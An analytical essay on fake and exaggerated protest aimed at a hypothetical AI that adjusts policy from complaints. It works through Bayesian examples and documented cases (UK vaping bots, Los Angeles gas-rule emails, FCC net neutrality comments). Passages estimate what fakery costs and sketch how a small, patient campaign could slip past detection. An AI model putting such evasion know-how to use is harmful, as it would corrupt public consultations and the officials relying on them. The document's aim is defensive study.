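# Manufactured and exaggerated protest under a governing AI that learns from dissent

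## Why an AI administrator that learns from protest invites fake protest

Governments learn from petitions, marches and angry letters that a policy hurts people, and the size of the protest gives them a rough idea of how many. An AI that makes or adjusts public policy could use the same evidence. Here, "administrator" means an AI that does so, treating visible dissent as evidence about what people want or suffer. Manufactured protest is dissent whose apparent size or origin is false because someone invented the participants, used their names without asking or secretly paid them.

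No AI governs in this way yet. Researchers know about the problem from mathematical models of learning and voting, and from agencies that ask the public for comments. Findings from either source apply to an AI administrator only to the extent that it resembles the model or agency studied.

The closest model for such an administrator is the assistance game, in which a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what that person values, and learns by observing what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves many people at once and tries to maximize some total of their welfare. The extended model describes an administrator if a city government replaces the robot and complaints replace the observed behavior.

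### What 5,000 complaints are worth

Suppose a city's administrator has closed a bus route. Ridership data suggested that few people would suffer, so it puts the probability that the closure causes serious hardship at 20%. Then 5,000 complaints arrive. (All the figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.)

Bayes' rule gives the new estimate. It needs two more numbers: how often a harmful closure draws that many complaints, and how often a harmless one does. Say that past closures put these at 60% and 3%. Then:

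P(harm | complaints) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.144 ≈ 83%

The 5,000 complaints moved the estimate from 20% to 83% because such a total is 20 times as likely after a harmful closure as after a harmless one. If every closure drew 5,000 complaints, they would leave the estimate at 20%.

The more a protest departs from what an observer expected, the more the observer learns from it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from one another's actions, describes the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's analysis of the Leipzig protests against the East German regime in 1989–91. In her account, even a small protest could reveal very strong opposition if it was larger than people expected, and a large one that fell modestly short of expectations could make the movement collapse. The observers in Leipzig were citizens,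 but the same reasoning applies to an AI that learns from protest.

The calculation changes when the administrator allows for fake complaints. The owner of a shopping center at the end of the route wants the bus back, and there is a 30% chance that he runs a campaign large enough to push the total past 5,000 whether or not the closure hurts anyone. A harmful closure now produces 5,000 complaints with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, and a harmless one with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 32%. The first probability is only 2.2 times the second, so the administrator estimates a 36% chance that the closure is harmful.

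| Chance of a fake campaign | 5,000 complaints if harmful | 5,000 complaints if harmless | Estimate of harm after 5,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| 10% | 64% | 13% | 56% |
| 30% | 72% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 80% | 52% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Most of the drop in the estimate happens while the chance of a campaign is still small. A 10% chance lowers the estimate by 27 percentage points, because it quadruples the chance of a big protest over a harmless closure and hardly changes the chance of one over a harmful closure. The estimate falls even if all 5,000 complaints are honest, so honest riders lose credibility because somebody else might be cheating.

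The table assumes that the owner is equally likely to run a campaign after a harmless closure as after a harmful one, which may be wrong. If he runs campaigns only after harmless closures, because he trusts the riders to complain about harmful ones themselves, the 36% drops to 32%. If he runs them only after harmful closures, it rises to 86%, slightly above the figure with no campaign. So the administrator has to know when organizers tend to act, as well as how often.

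### Where the incentive comes from

The owner's campaign makes sense only because the administrator responds to complaints. His expected gain is the increase in the probability of reopening, times what reopening is worth to him, minus the cost of the campaign. If reopening is worth $200,000 to him and 5,000 complaints would raise its chance from 10% to 60%, he gains by faking them as long as the campaign costs less than $100,000. If the city's system ignored complaints, the increase would be zero and he would save his money. A convincing fake protest is therefore worth more when the administrator is more responsive, meaning that it changes policy more readily when people express real grievances.

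Discounting turnout doesn't eliminate manipulative protest. In Lohmann's (1993) *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, the leader knows that some protesters act only to manipulate and discounts the turnout accordingly, but those people still protest.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in assistance games. When a robot serves one person, the two share a goal, so the person has every reason to teach it well. When it serves several people, it works toward their total benefit while each person cares about their own share, so a person can gain by misleading it. In a small grid-world simulation, Fickinger and colleagues computed a person's best strategy when the robot learns from two people. Acting honestly worked best when the other person had overlapping tastes, but when the other person valued something else entirely, the best strategy their program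 found was a misleading one.

They also used a classic theorem about voting to prove a limit. When people care much more about what the robot does later than about the behavior it learns from, only two sorts of deterministic rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do: rules that let one person dictate the outcome, and rules that allow only two possible outcomes. A majority vote among registered residents on whether to open or close a bus route is a rule of the second sort, and it would give no resident a reason to vote against their own wishes. But an administrator that counts complaints has no fixed list of voters and lets each person state how badly they suffer, and the two-outcome exception covers neither of these features.

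The paper's more hopeful result is that people have less incentive to mislead the robot if they must live with the choices they make while it is learning, because misleading choices then hurt them too. Fickinger and colleagues call this a natural form of mechanism design, the study of rules that give good outcomes when participants act in their own interest on private information. This protection is very weak when a complaint takes only a minute to send.

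AI is making complaints even easier to produce. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of submissions to government. They reason that people submit when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so easier writing should bring more submissions. Their method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and a few involved organized campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter rolls. Easier writing helps both the rider with a grievance and the shopping-center owner, and the administrator receives complaints from both.

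### Four ways to mislead the administrator

Faking a protest can mean several different things, and a defense against one may do nothing about another.

The crudest method is to invent people. One actor runs many identities, which computer scientists call Sybils, to be counted as several people. Sometimes an actor can inflate the count without creating any identities. Until September 2026, the comment form on regulations.gov, the website where US agencies collect public comments on proposed rules, asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the displayed total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

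Impersonation uses the names of real people. If the shopping-center owner files complaints under the names of 5,000 residents, a check against the city register will match every name, even though the residents didn't write the complaints.

A third method is to pay real people secretly. The owner might pay residents who never take the bus to complain about it, or pay riders who really are upset for their time and travel. Those riders believe what they say, but their turnout no longer shows how much they were willing to give up to say it.

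Sincere people also exaggerate. A rider who faces ten extra minutes on the way to work writes that she will lose her job, because the administrator gives more weight to lost jobs. This strategic exaggeration is not manufactured protest, since the person and the grievance are both real, but it can still do great damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the common training method in which people compare an AI's possible actions and the AI learns from their choices. It shows that in the worst case a single participant who misreports can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, one person who disagrees with everybody else overstates a preference about something that in fact matters to nobody. The theorem is about a simplified model of preferences, which is far from a city's complaints office, but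 it shows that one person's exaggeration can be enough to distort what an AI learns.

Three tests separate these cases. Is the person real? Is the view theirs? Is the stated intensity true?

| Kind of manipulation | Real person? | Their own view? | True intensity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | No | No one holds it | No one feels it |
| Impersonated people | Yes, but they took no part | No | No |
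| Secretly paid or subsidized people | Yes | Not if the money bought the opinion | Doubtful, since someone else bore the cost |
| Sincere people who exaggerate | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two tests concern who is behind a message and why they sent it, which the text alone cannot settle. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) distinguish the content of a message from its context in this way, and argue that generative AI makes the context harder to identify. They also distinguish truth from truthfulness, which helps with the third test. A rider who honestly expects to lose her job because she is mistaken about the bus timetable passes, and the administrator can correct her error by checking the facts.

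Much behavior that looks suspicious passes all three tests. A rider may copy a union's template or have a chatbot write her complaint and still be a real person who means every word. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), a study of an AI writing tool on Change.org, found that the tool changed the petitions without making them more successful, and warned that increasingly uniform language could weaken the signals that mark a petition as authentic. Organizing a protest isn't deceptive in itself either. Astroturfing is deceptive because it disguises an organized campaign as spontaneous action by ordinary citizens.

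### Two ways to be wrong

The administrator can reopen a route nobody needs because of false complaints, or keep it closed while real riders can't get to work or to a doctor. Robustness, meaning how little policy changes in response to false or inflated grievances, protects against the first error, and responsiveness protects against the second.

With a given body of evidence, reducing wrongful reopenings increases missed hardship, and vice versa. If the chance of a campaign is still 30% and the administrator reopens any route that draws 5,000 complaints, it will wrongly reopen 32% of harmless closures and miss 28% of harmful ones. A designer worried about wrongful reopenings might raise the threshold to 20,000. If only one campaign in three could reach that total, the chance of facing such a campaign falls to 10%. If genuine complaints reach it after 20% of harmful closures and no harmless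 ones, the administrator will wrongly reopen only 10% of harmless closures but miss 72% of harmful ones.

The administrator's threshold for acting should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless reopening is as bad as unrelieved hardship, the administrator should act when its estimated probability of harm passes 50%, so at the 36% from the earlier calculation the route stays closed. If unrelieved hardship is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25% and the same complaints reopen the route. But the lower threshold also makes the owner's campaign more likely to succeed, which gives the owner more reason to run it.

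Making complaints harder to file can reduce genuine complaints without reducing fake ones. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees and in-person appointments most discourage poorer and less digitally literate people, and may not deter determined adversaries at all. A city that charged for complaints could hear from fewer harmed riders and just as often from the shopping center.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a learning rule that never gives any of its k participants a reason to misreport delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the welfare that the best policy would. This again follows from the voting theorem, because such a rule must follow one person or confine itself to two options. Under extra assumptions, their median-based method removes most of the incentive to lie and still approaches the best policy as the number of people and the amount of data grow. The worst case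 is therefore not inevitable, but it rules out a perfect general-purpose fix. The administrator needs better evidence to reduce both errors at once, because changing the threshold doesn't provide any.

### What governments already let AI read

Governments have begun to use AI to read public input, but not to make the decisions. The UK has gone further than most with a tool called Consult. DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology department's official record of the tool, says that the tool lists topics for each consultation question and matches responses to them, and that civil servants then analyze the results. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the output, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

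The announcement's headline comparison slightly overstates Consult's performance. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. Consult still does well on a fairer comparison using F1 scores, a standard measure of agreement. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Demand for the tool now exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) sign-up page gives 2027 for a full rollout across government.

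*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to the same article. The Environmental Protection Agency may use AI to pick out substantive comments, sort their arguments and summarize them, while humans draft the replies. Some of this is a response to the public's own use of AI. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments brought in AI tools explicitly to cope with the surge in 21 of their 84 cases.

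This kind of sorting does not answer the three tests. A topic list can show that 5,000 responses mention hardship, but not whether 5,000 people wrote them. The US comment form does not settle this either. According to EPA, an anonymous commenter only has to write a comment and pass a CAPTCHA, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify humans.

Automated reading also creates a new way to make the second error. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every automated summary determines which views an institution sees and which disappear. The loss can also be deliberate. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the civil-rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned that officials could have an AI discard any comment that mentions race or gender.

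These agencies differ from an AI administrator that learns from protest mostly because they don't have to act on numbers. EPA tells the public that "the comment process is not a vote," and Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies pay somewhat more attention to volume. AI would group comments by the issues they raise and count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, though not as independent technical evidence. He also proposes identity checks, which would be necessary because once the count affects the decision, someone will find it worth paying to inflate it.

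## What fake and orchestrated participation has done to real decisions

People already inflate comment counts, some by paying and others without spending money, even though officials have no duty to follow those counts. The best-documented cases come from public consultations in Britain and the United States. Because human officials made the decisions, these cases are better evidence of how much fake participation an AI administrator might receive than of how it would react.

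### The British vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK health department asked the public about a plan to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later. It also asked about youth vaping, including a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. The consultation ran for eight weeks and drew 118,756 responses. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), bots submitted 90,835 of these, about 76%. The department discarded them and analyzed the other 27,921.

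Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained the contents of the discarded responses through a freedom of information request. They published their analysis, *Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations*, in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the paper, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

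Maani and Gilmore calculated that if the department had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. With the bots removed, 79.6% supported them. (The official percentages give 80.7% opposed if every genuine respondent answered the question. Respondents could skip questions, which may explain the small difference.)

Far fewer bots would have been enough to reverse the result. Among genuine respondents, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them, a gap of about 17,200 people if all of them answered. That many fake objections would have produced a tie, and whoever ran the bots sent more than five times as many.

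The excess submissions probably made the bots easier to catch. Department staff noticed data that didn't match how a person moves through the online form, and many duplicates arriving in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The bots therefore didn't change the decision, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

Nobody can say what would have happened if the department had missed them. The government called the case for a ban "finely balanced", because disposable vapes help some adults stop smoking, and it justified the ban by the vapes' environmental damage, low price and convenience. Those reasons would still have applied if most responses had opposed the ban, but a count showing four people in five against it would have given ministers a reason to hesitate and the vaping industry a figure to quote.

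Outsiders have had to take the department's word for much of this. It refused the researchers' first request because of the cost, then refused a narrower one, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released the answers, but Maani and Gilmore still couldn't check how it had decided which responses were fake. The answers make the department's conclusion plausible, since 90,000 people filling in a long form by hand are unlikely to have all stopped at the same three questions. But the answers don't show whether subtler fakes remain among the 27,921.

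The sender is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore wrote that the information they received did not allow them to attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship", though they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and resembled earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. The consultation offers little support for blaming that industry. It required respondents to disclose any tobacco links, and of those who disclosed links and answered the question on disposable vapes, 64% favored restricting them. But people running a covert campaign wouldn't have disclosed their links, and the department did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

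The published evidence doesn't support several news reports that AI bots generated the responses. The bots left all 27 of the form's boxes for written comments empty, so a short script that repeatedly selected the same answers could have produced the responses. Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026), written for doctors, and the Guardian both attributed the responses to AI bots. The University of Bath's official announcement of the research, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), refers only to bots.

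### The emails about gas heaters in Los Angeles

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, then voted seven to five to reject the rules.

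The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises its use of AI. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. The Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and that he did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for the campaign.

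District staff had reasons besides the volume of emails to be suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reported that several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. A shared address proves little, because a company that forwards letters for its users might send them all from one account. To tell whether the emails were fake, staff had to find out whether the people named had agreed to send them.

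The staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the letters, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent them, and three knew nothing about them.

Five replies are too few to estimate precisely how many emails were unauthorized, even though three of them (60%) were denials. If the five people were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95% confidence interval for the unauthorized share would run from about 15% to 95%. At 15%, a sample of five would contain three or more denials about one time in 40, and at 95% it would contain three or fewer about equally often. Of 20,000 emails, anywhere from about 3,000 to about 19,000 could have been sent without permission.

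Even that range is too narrow, because the five people who replied chose to do so. The share of unauthorized letters among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who stayed silent had sent theirs, to almost 99%, if none had. People who learn that someone has used their name might be especially keen to reply, and invented people can't reply at all. The 172 may not represent the other senders either. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the staff had already examined language patterns and metadata. If they wrote mainly to people whose emails looked suspicious, the rate of denials would be higher than in the whole batch. Some people who denied sending a letter may also have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten.

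The district correctly concluded that it couldn't judge the batch as a whole. But with replies from about 100 randomly chosen people, it could have estimated the unauthorized share to within ten percentage points.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, gave a more innocent account, telling a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people in the region from its database. If so, 20,000 emails would mean that roughly 4% of them agreed to send one. Takemura reported that Clevinger also denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. The district did not conclude that AI had written the emails, despite headlines to that effect.

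Whether the people named in the emails consented matters more than whether AI wrote them. If 20,000 residents agreed to send a letter somebody else drafted, the protest was orchestrated but real. If CiviClick or a subcontractor used their names without asking, it was impersonation, even if a human wrote every word. In February 2026, state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would let California agencies ignore AI-generated comments. On the evidence so far, the board could not have used the bill to decide which of these emails to discard.

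#### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed that they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he did so in a sponsored article promoting the campaign. The most useful testimony comes from Evan George of UCLA, who watched the meeting. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, he recalled that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One board member said that some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town.

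But the board also faced plenty of real opposition. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The gas utility and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write and testify against the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many objected to the cost of new appliances or worried about the power grid. The area's top federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

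The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides, so a small influence could have decided the vote. The available evidence can't separate the influence of the emails from that of the mayors, the prosecutor and the real residents, many of whom were making the same argument. An elected official who already hears complaints from mayors may find 20,000 emails believable because of those complaints.

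The same doubts have come up elsewhere. In another campaign that involved CiviClick, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the apparent senders hadn't written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, comments opposing air-quality rules arrived through a different company's platform, and ten people denied sending the ones in their names. These denials make it harder to dismiss the three in Los Angeles as lapses of memory, but they don't show what share of the messages in any campaign was fake.

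### When a company helps real people to object

AI can enlarge a protest by real people, as a European dispute shows. In July 2026, two Dutch broadcasters alleged that AI had generated one in three responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco laws, and they implicated the tobacco company Philip Morris International (Torbidoni, 2026). The company replied that it was helping people to participate.

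Philip Morris told DutchNews.nl that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable, and denied steering anyone's answers (*Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*). A group of Dutch lung specialists complained that the AI tool helped opponents of the EU rules build their arguments but offered supporters nothing.

If the company is right, the responses came from real people with views of their own. Their number would still be a poor measure of public opinion, because only one side had help. In the bus example, the shopping-center owner could openly create the same imbalance by setting up a complaint-writing service for riders who want the route back and nothing for residents who prefer the savings. The administrator would wrong real riders if it rejected their complaints as fake, but if it compared the two totals, the result would reflect the owner's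 spending as well as the public's wishes.

The same thing happened in Britain on a larger scale without AI. When the government consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from organized campaigns. Maani and Gilmore cite this as an earlier attempt at manipulation, but a campaign response can come from a real person who agrees with the prepared text they sign.

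### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

The largest known case began in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated for several years and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

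Both sides of the argument benefited:

| Who produced the comments | Position | Fake comments | Whose names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working on a campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | More than 8.5 million | Mostly real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student | Against repeal | 7.7 million | Invented people |
| An unidentified source | Against repeal | 1.6 million | Invented people |

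The student used software to generate names and addresses and submit the comments. The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million and relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details by offering them gift cards or entry into prize draws. These companies were supposed to invite people to support the repeal and pass on the names of those who agreed, but most of them faked people's agreement.

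The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the people running the campaign had ignored warning signs. A client can order a genuine campaign and unknowingly receive a fake one, because a contractor paid for each name will find it cheaper to invent consent than to obtain it. CiviClick's campaign created some of the same pressure. Klink said that the company had guaranteed its results in advance, which is hard to do when the results depend on whether strangers choose to take part.

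Journalists and researchers noticed the fakery when they found identical texts under thousands of names and contacted people who denied writing them. It took subpoenas to find out who was responsible, and even then the source of 1.6 million comments remained unknown.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived, approved it three to two along party lines, and said in its order that it did not rely on the number of comments. But the investigators found that the industry wanted a large total to give the commission's chairman political cover. Fake protest used this way helps an official defend a decision already made, rather than changing the official's mind.

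The fake comments badly distorted the apparent state of public opinion. There were 8.5 million on one side and 9.3 million on the other, so a simple count suggested a divided public. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), the Stanford researcher Ryan Singel set aside duplicated texts and found about 800,000 unique comments, 99.7% of which opposed the repeal. That figure is not an estimate of what Americans in general thought, because his method also removed sincere people who had used a form letter, and people who write their own comments tend to care more than most. Still, the fake comments on the two sides did not cancel each other out, since together they hid the overwhelming majority against the repeal among people who wrote their own comments.

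### Whether officials respond to volume

Two kinds of research bear on whether officials pay attention to mass comments, and they measure different kinds of attention.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would notice that a machine had written to them. In a 2020 field experiment, published as *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, wrote the others. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues. If legislators or their staff could spot the GPT-3 emails, they should have answered fewer of them.

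In Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment, legislators' offices could hardly tell GPT-3's letters from students' letters. On three issues, response rates showed no statistically significant difference. On the other three, legislators answered the AI's letters less often, by about 4% on average. Across all six issues, they answered about 15.4% of the AI's letters and 17.3% of the students'. Current models write far more convincingly than GPT-3 did, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and offices have little hope of telling the difference from the text. A reply is a courtesy, though, and the experiment did not test whether any legislator changed a vote.

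*Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, came closer to measuring effects on policy. It examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled mass comment campaigns, in which an organization gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. The agency was less responsive to these than to comments with more technical substance. Ignoring the number of comments may not be the only reason, since campaigns often demand sweeping changes that the agency has no legal power to make, while a technical comment may ask it to correct one figure.

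This fits what happened at the FCC. US agencies must answer significant arguments but do not have to count how many people make them, so many comments repeating one argument give them little reason to change a rule. The South Coast board's members, by contrast, are mostly local politicians, and they talked about their constituents when they explained their votes. The British health department falls in between, since it published the percentages for each question and described them as evidence of public support, but gave other reasons for its decision.

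An AI administrator that learns from protest would resemble the South Coast board more than the FCC. This comparison goes beyond the evidence, because no one has measured how an AI in government would react to a comment campaign. Eighteen million fake comments had so little effect at the FCC partly because the commission wasn't using the number of comments to make its decision. The AI administrator would lack that protection, so the FCC's experience is little reason to think it would be safe from fake comments.

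### What fakery costs and how much of it goes unseen

The broadband industry's campaign paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. At that rate, the shopping-center owner could buy 5,000 complaints for about $2,500, far less than the $100,000 his campaign is worth to him. A small order for names in one city would surely cost more per name, but even at 20 times the price he would spend less than half of that $100,000.

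Punishment adds to the expected cost of faking participation, though perhaps not by much. Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay about $4.4 million in penalties, slightly more than the industry had spent on the comments. The penalties came four years after the comments and fell on the contractors. Nobody has publicly identified or punished the sender of the British bots.

Fakes made up 76% of responses in Britain and about 80% at the FCC, the two clearest cases. These shares depend heavily on how few real people take part. Once someone has written a script, sending 90,000 responses takes hardly more effort than sending 9,000, while the number of genuine responses stays the same. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how many fakes the sender chose to send. An administrator shouldn't assume that three in four complaints will usually be fake, or that a smaller share is safe.

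Small campaigns matter most where opinion is evenly divided. The British consultation also asked whether specialist vape shops should be exempt from limits on displaying vapes, and 48.5% of genuine respondents said yes while 46.1% said no. Even if all 27,921 of them answered, about 670 fake votes against the exemption would have produced a tie. Someone could have sent 12 a day for eight weeks, from different addresses and with every page filled in. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but the warning signs that exposed the 90,835 responses would not have revealed it.

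The main weakness of the known cases as a guide to the threat is that they leave out patient organizers who avoid mistakes. As Maani told the Guardian, "what we can't catch, we don't know about." People noticed the known cases because the organizers were greedy or careless. Bots sent duplicates from a few addresses, an email thanked an official for opposing his own agency's rule, and fake comments used the names of people whom reporters could telephone.

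Some campaigns are never discovered, so the true number must be higher than the known number. The typical campaign is probably also smaller than the famous ones, because size attracts attention. The effect on decisions is harder to judge, because a list of known cases will tend to contain too many failures. Fakes that officials catch in time, as they did in Britain, do no harm but still enter the record, while nobody investigates the ones that officials mistake for real public opinion.

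An administrator can use these cases to estimate roughly what a fake complaint costs and how many one person can send, but not how often to expect a campaign, which it needs to know to apply Bayes' rule. Estimating that would require examining a representative sample of consultations, including ones that looked normal, as thoroughly as the New York investigators examined the FCC's. Without such a study, one designer could defend a 10% chance of a campaign and another 30%, and in the bus example that difference determines whether 5,000 complaints make harm more likely than not.

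## When uncertainty about fake participants makes protest uninformative

A designer who can't tell whether the chance of a fake campaign is 10% or 30% also has to consider how honest people will react. In the bus example, suspicion changed what the administrator believed but not what riders did. A rider who expects the city to dismiss her complaint as fake has less reason to send it. If many riders stay silent for this reason, the administrator learns less from the complaints that still arrive, which gives it more reason to dismiss them.

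The economists Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, modeled this feedback and found that it can make a protest completely uninformative. Their policy maker is abstract, so the results apply to an AI administrator only if it also interprets turnout using Bayes' rule and decides after seeing the turnout, without committing in advance to a fixed response.

### How the model works

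A policy is either harmful or harmless, and a policy maker must decide whether to change it. The policy maker initially believes the policy is harmful with probability q, and changes it only if that probability rises above μ. Every citizen wants a harmful policy changed and a harmless one kept. Each has a private signal, such as her own experience of the bus closure, that is right more often than not. Citizens can only take part or stay out, so nobody can exaggerate.

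The burden of taking part differs from person to person and is negative for people who enjoy protesting. In the simplest version, it is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A citizen takes part if her burden is below the expected benefit of adding to the turnout. That benefit depends on the stakes, u, and on how likely extra turnout is to change the decision. She counts the benefit to everyone, because in a large protest her chance of changing the decision is too small to justify much effort for her own sake.

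Activists also turn up, whatever the truth is. Their number, as a fraction of the citizen population, is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. This noise can represent fake or secretly paid participants, counting errors, or people who came to see their friends. The policy maker sees only the total turnout, and acts if it exceeds the level at which the probability of harm reaches μ.

People with high costs never take part, and people who enjoy protesting enough always do. Those in between take part only if their own experience points to harm. They are the only reason that turnout differs between a harmful policy and a harmless one. Informativeness, meaning how well the protest distinguishes the two situations, is that difference divided by the noise:

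p = (expected turnout if harmful − expected turnout if harmless) / σ

In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do, an informative protest must satisfy this equation:

p = (u / σ²) × Z × φ(κ)

The term u/σ² compares the stakes with the noise. The noise is squared because it both hides the difference in turnout and makes extra participation less likely to change the decision.

Z measures how much citizens know. It is the product of three numbers: how much more often people have bad experiences when the policy is harmful, how much such an experience changes a person's belief, and 1 + q(1 − μ)/((1 − q)μ), which corrects for the policy maker's starting belief and threshold.

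The last term, φ(κ), is the height of the standard bell curve at κ. Here κ is the distance from the expected turnout under a harmful policy up to the policy maker's threshold, in units of noise. The curve is highest when that distance is zero, because a few extra protesters are then most likely to make the difference. The distance depends on p itself:

κ = −p/2 + (1/p) × ln[(1 − q)μ / (q(1 − μ))]

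So p appears on both sides of the equation, because how informative everyone expects the protest to be determines the policy maker's threshold, which determines who turns up, which determines how informative the protest is. In equilibrium, the protest is as informative as everyone expects. p = 0 is always an equilibrium, since nobody has reason to protest if the policy maker ignores protests, and the policy maker has no reason to heed a protest that carries no information.

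### The sudden collapse

Suppose that 10,000 riders use the closed route and that an AI administrator takes the policy maker's part. It starts at 50% and reopens the route only if the probability of harm passes 60%. Each rider's experience is right 80% of the time, and the stakes are 0.25. Then Z is 1.667 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the equation becomes:

p = (0.15 / σ²) × φ(−p/2 + 0.405/p)

With noise of 0.25, the highest solution is p = 0.956. (At that value κ is −0.054, the curve's height is 0.3984, and 2.4 × 0.3984 = 0.956.) About 6,860 riders complain if the closure is harmful and 4,470 if it is harmless. The administrator reopens the route if total complaints, after allowing for the average number of activists, exceed about 6,720.

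| Noise (σ) | Highest informativeness (p) | Riders who act on their own experience | Chance of reopening if harmful | Chance of reopening if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.38 | 46% | 65% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 40% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 31% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Informativeness falls steadily until the noise reaches about 0.328. There it drops from 0.40 straight to zero.

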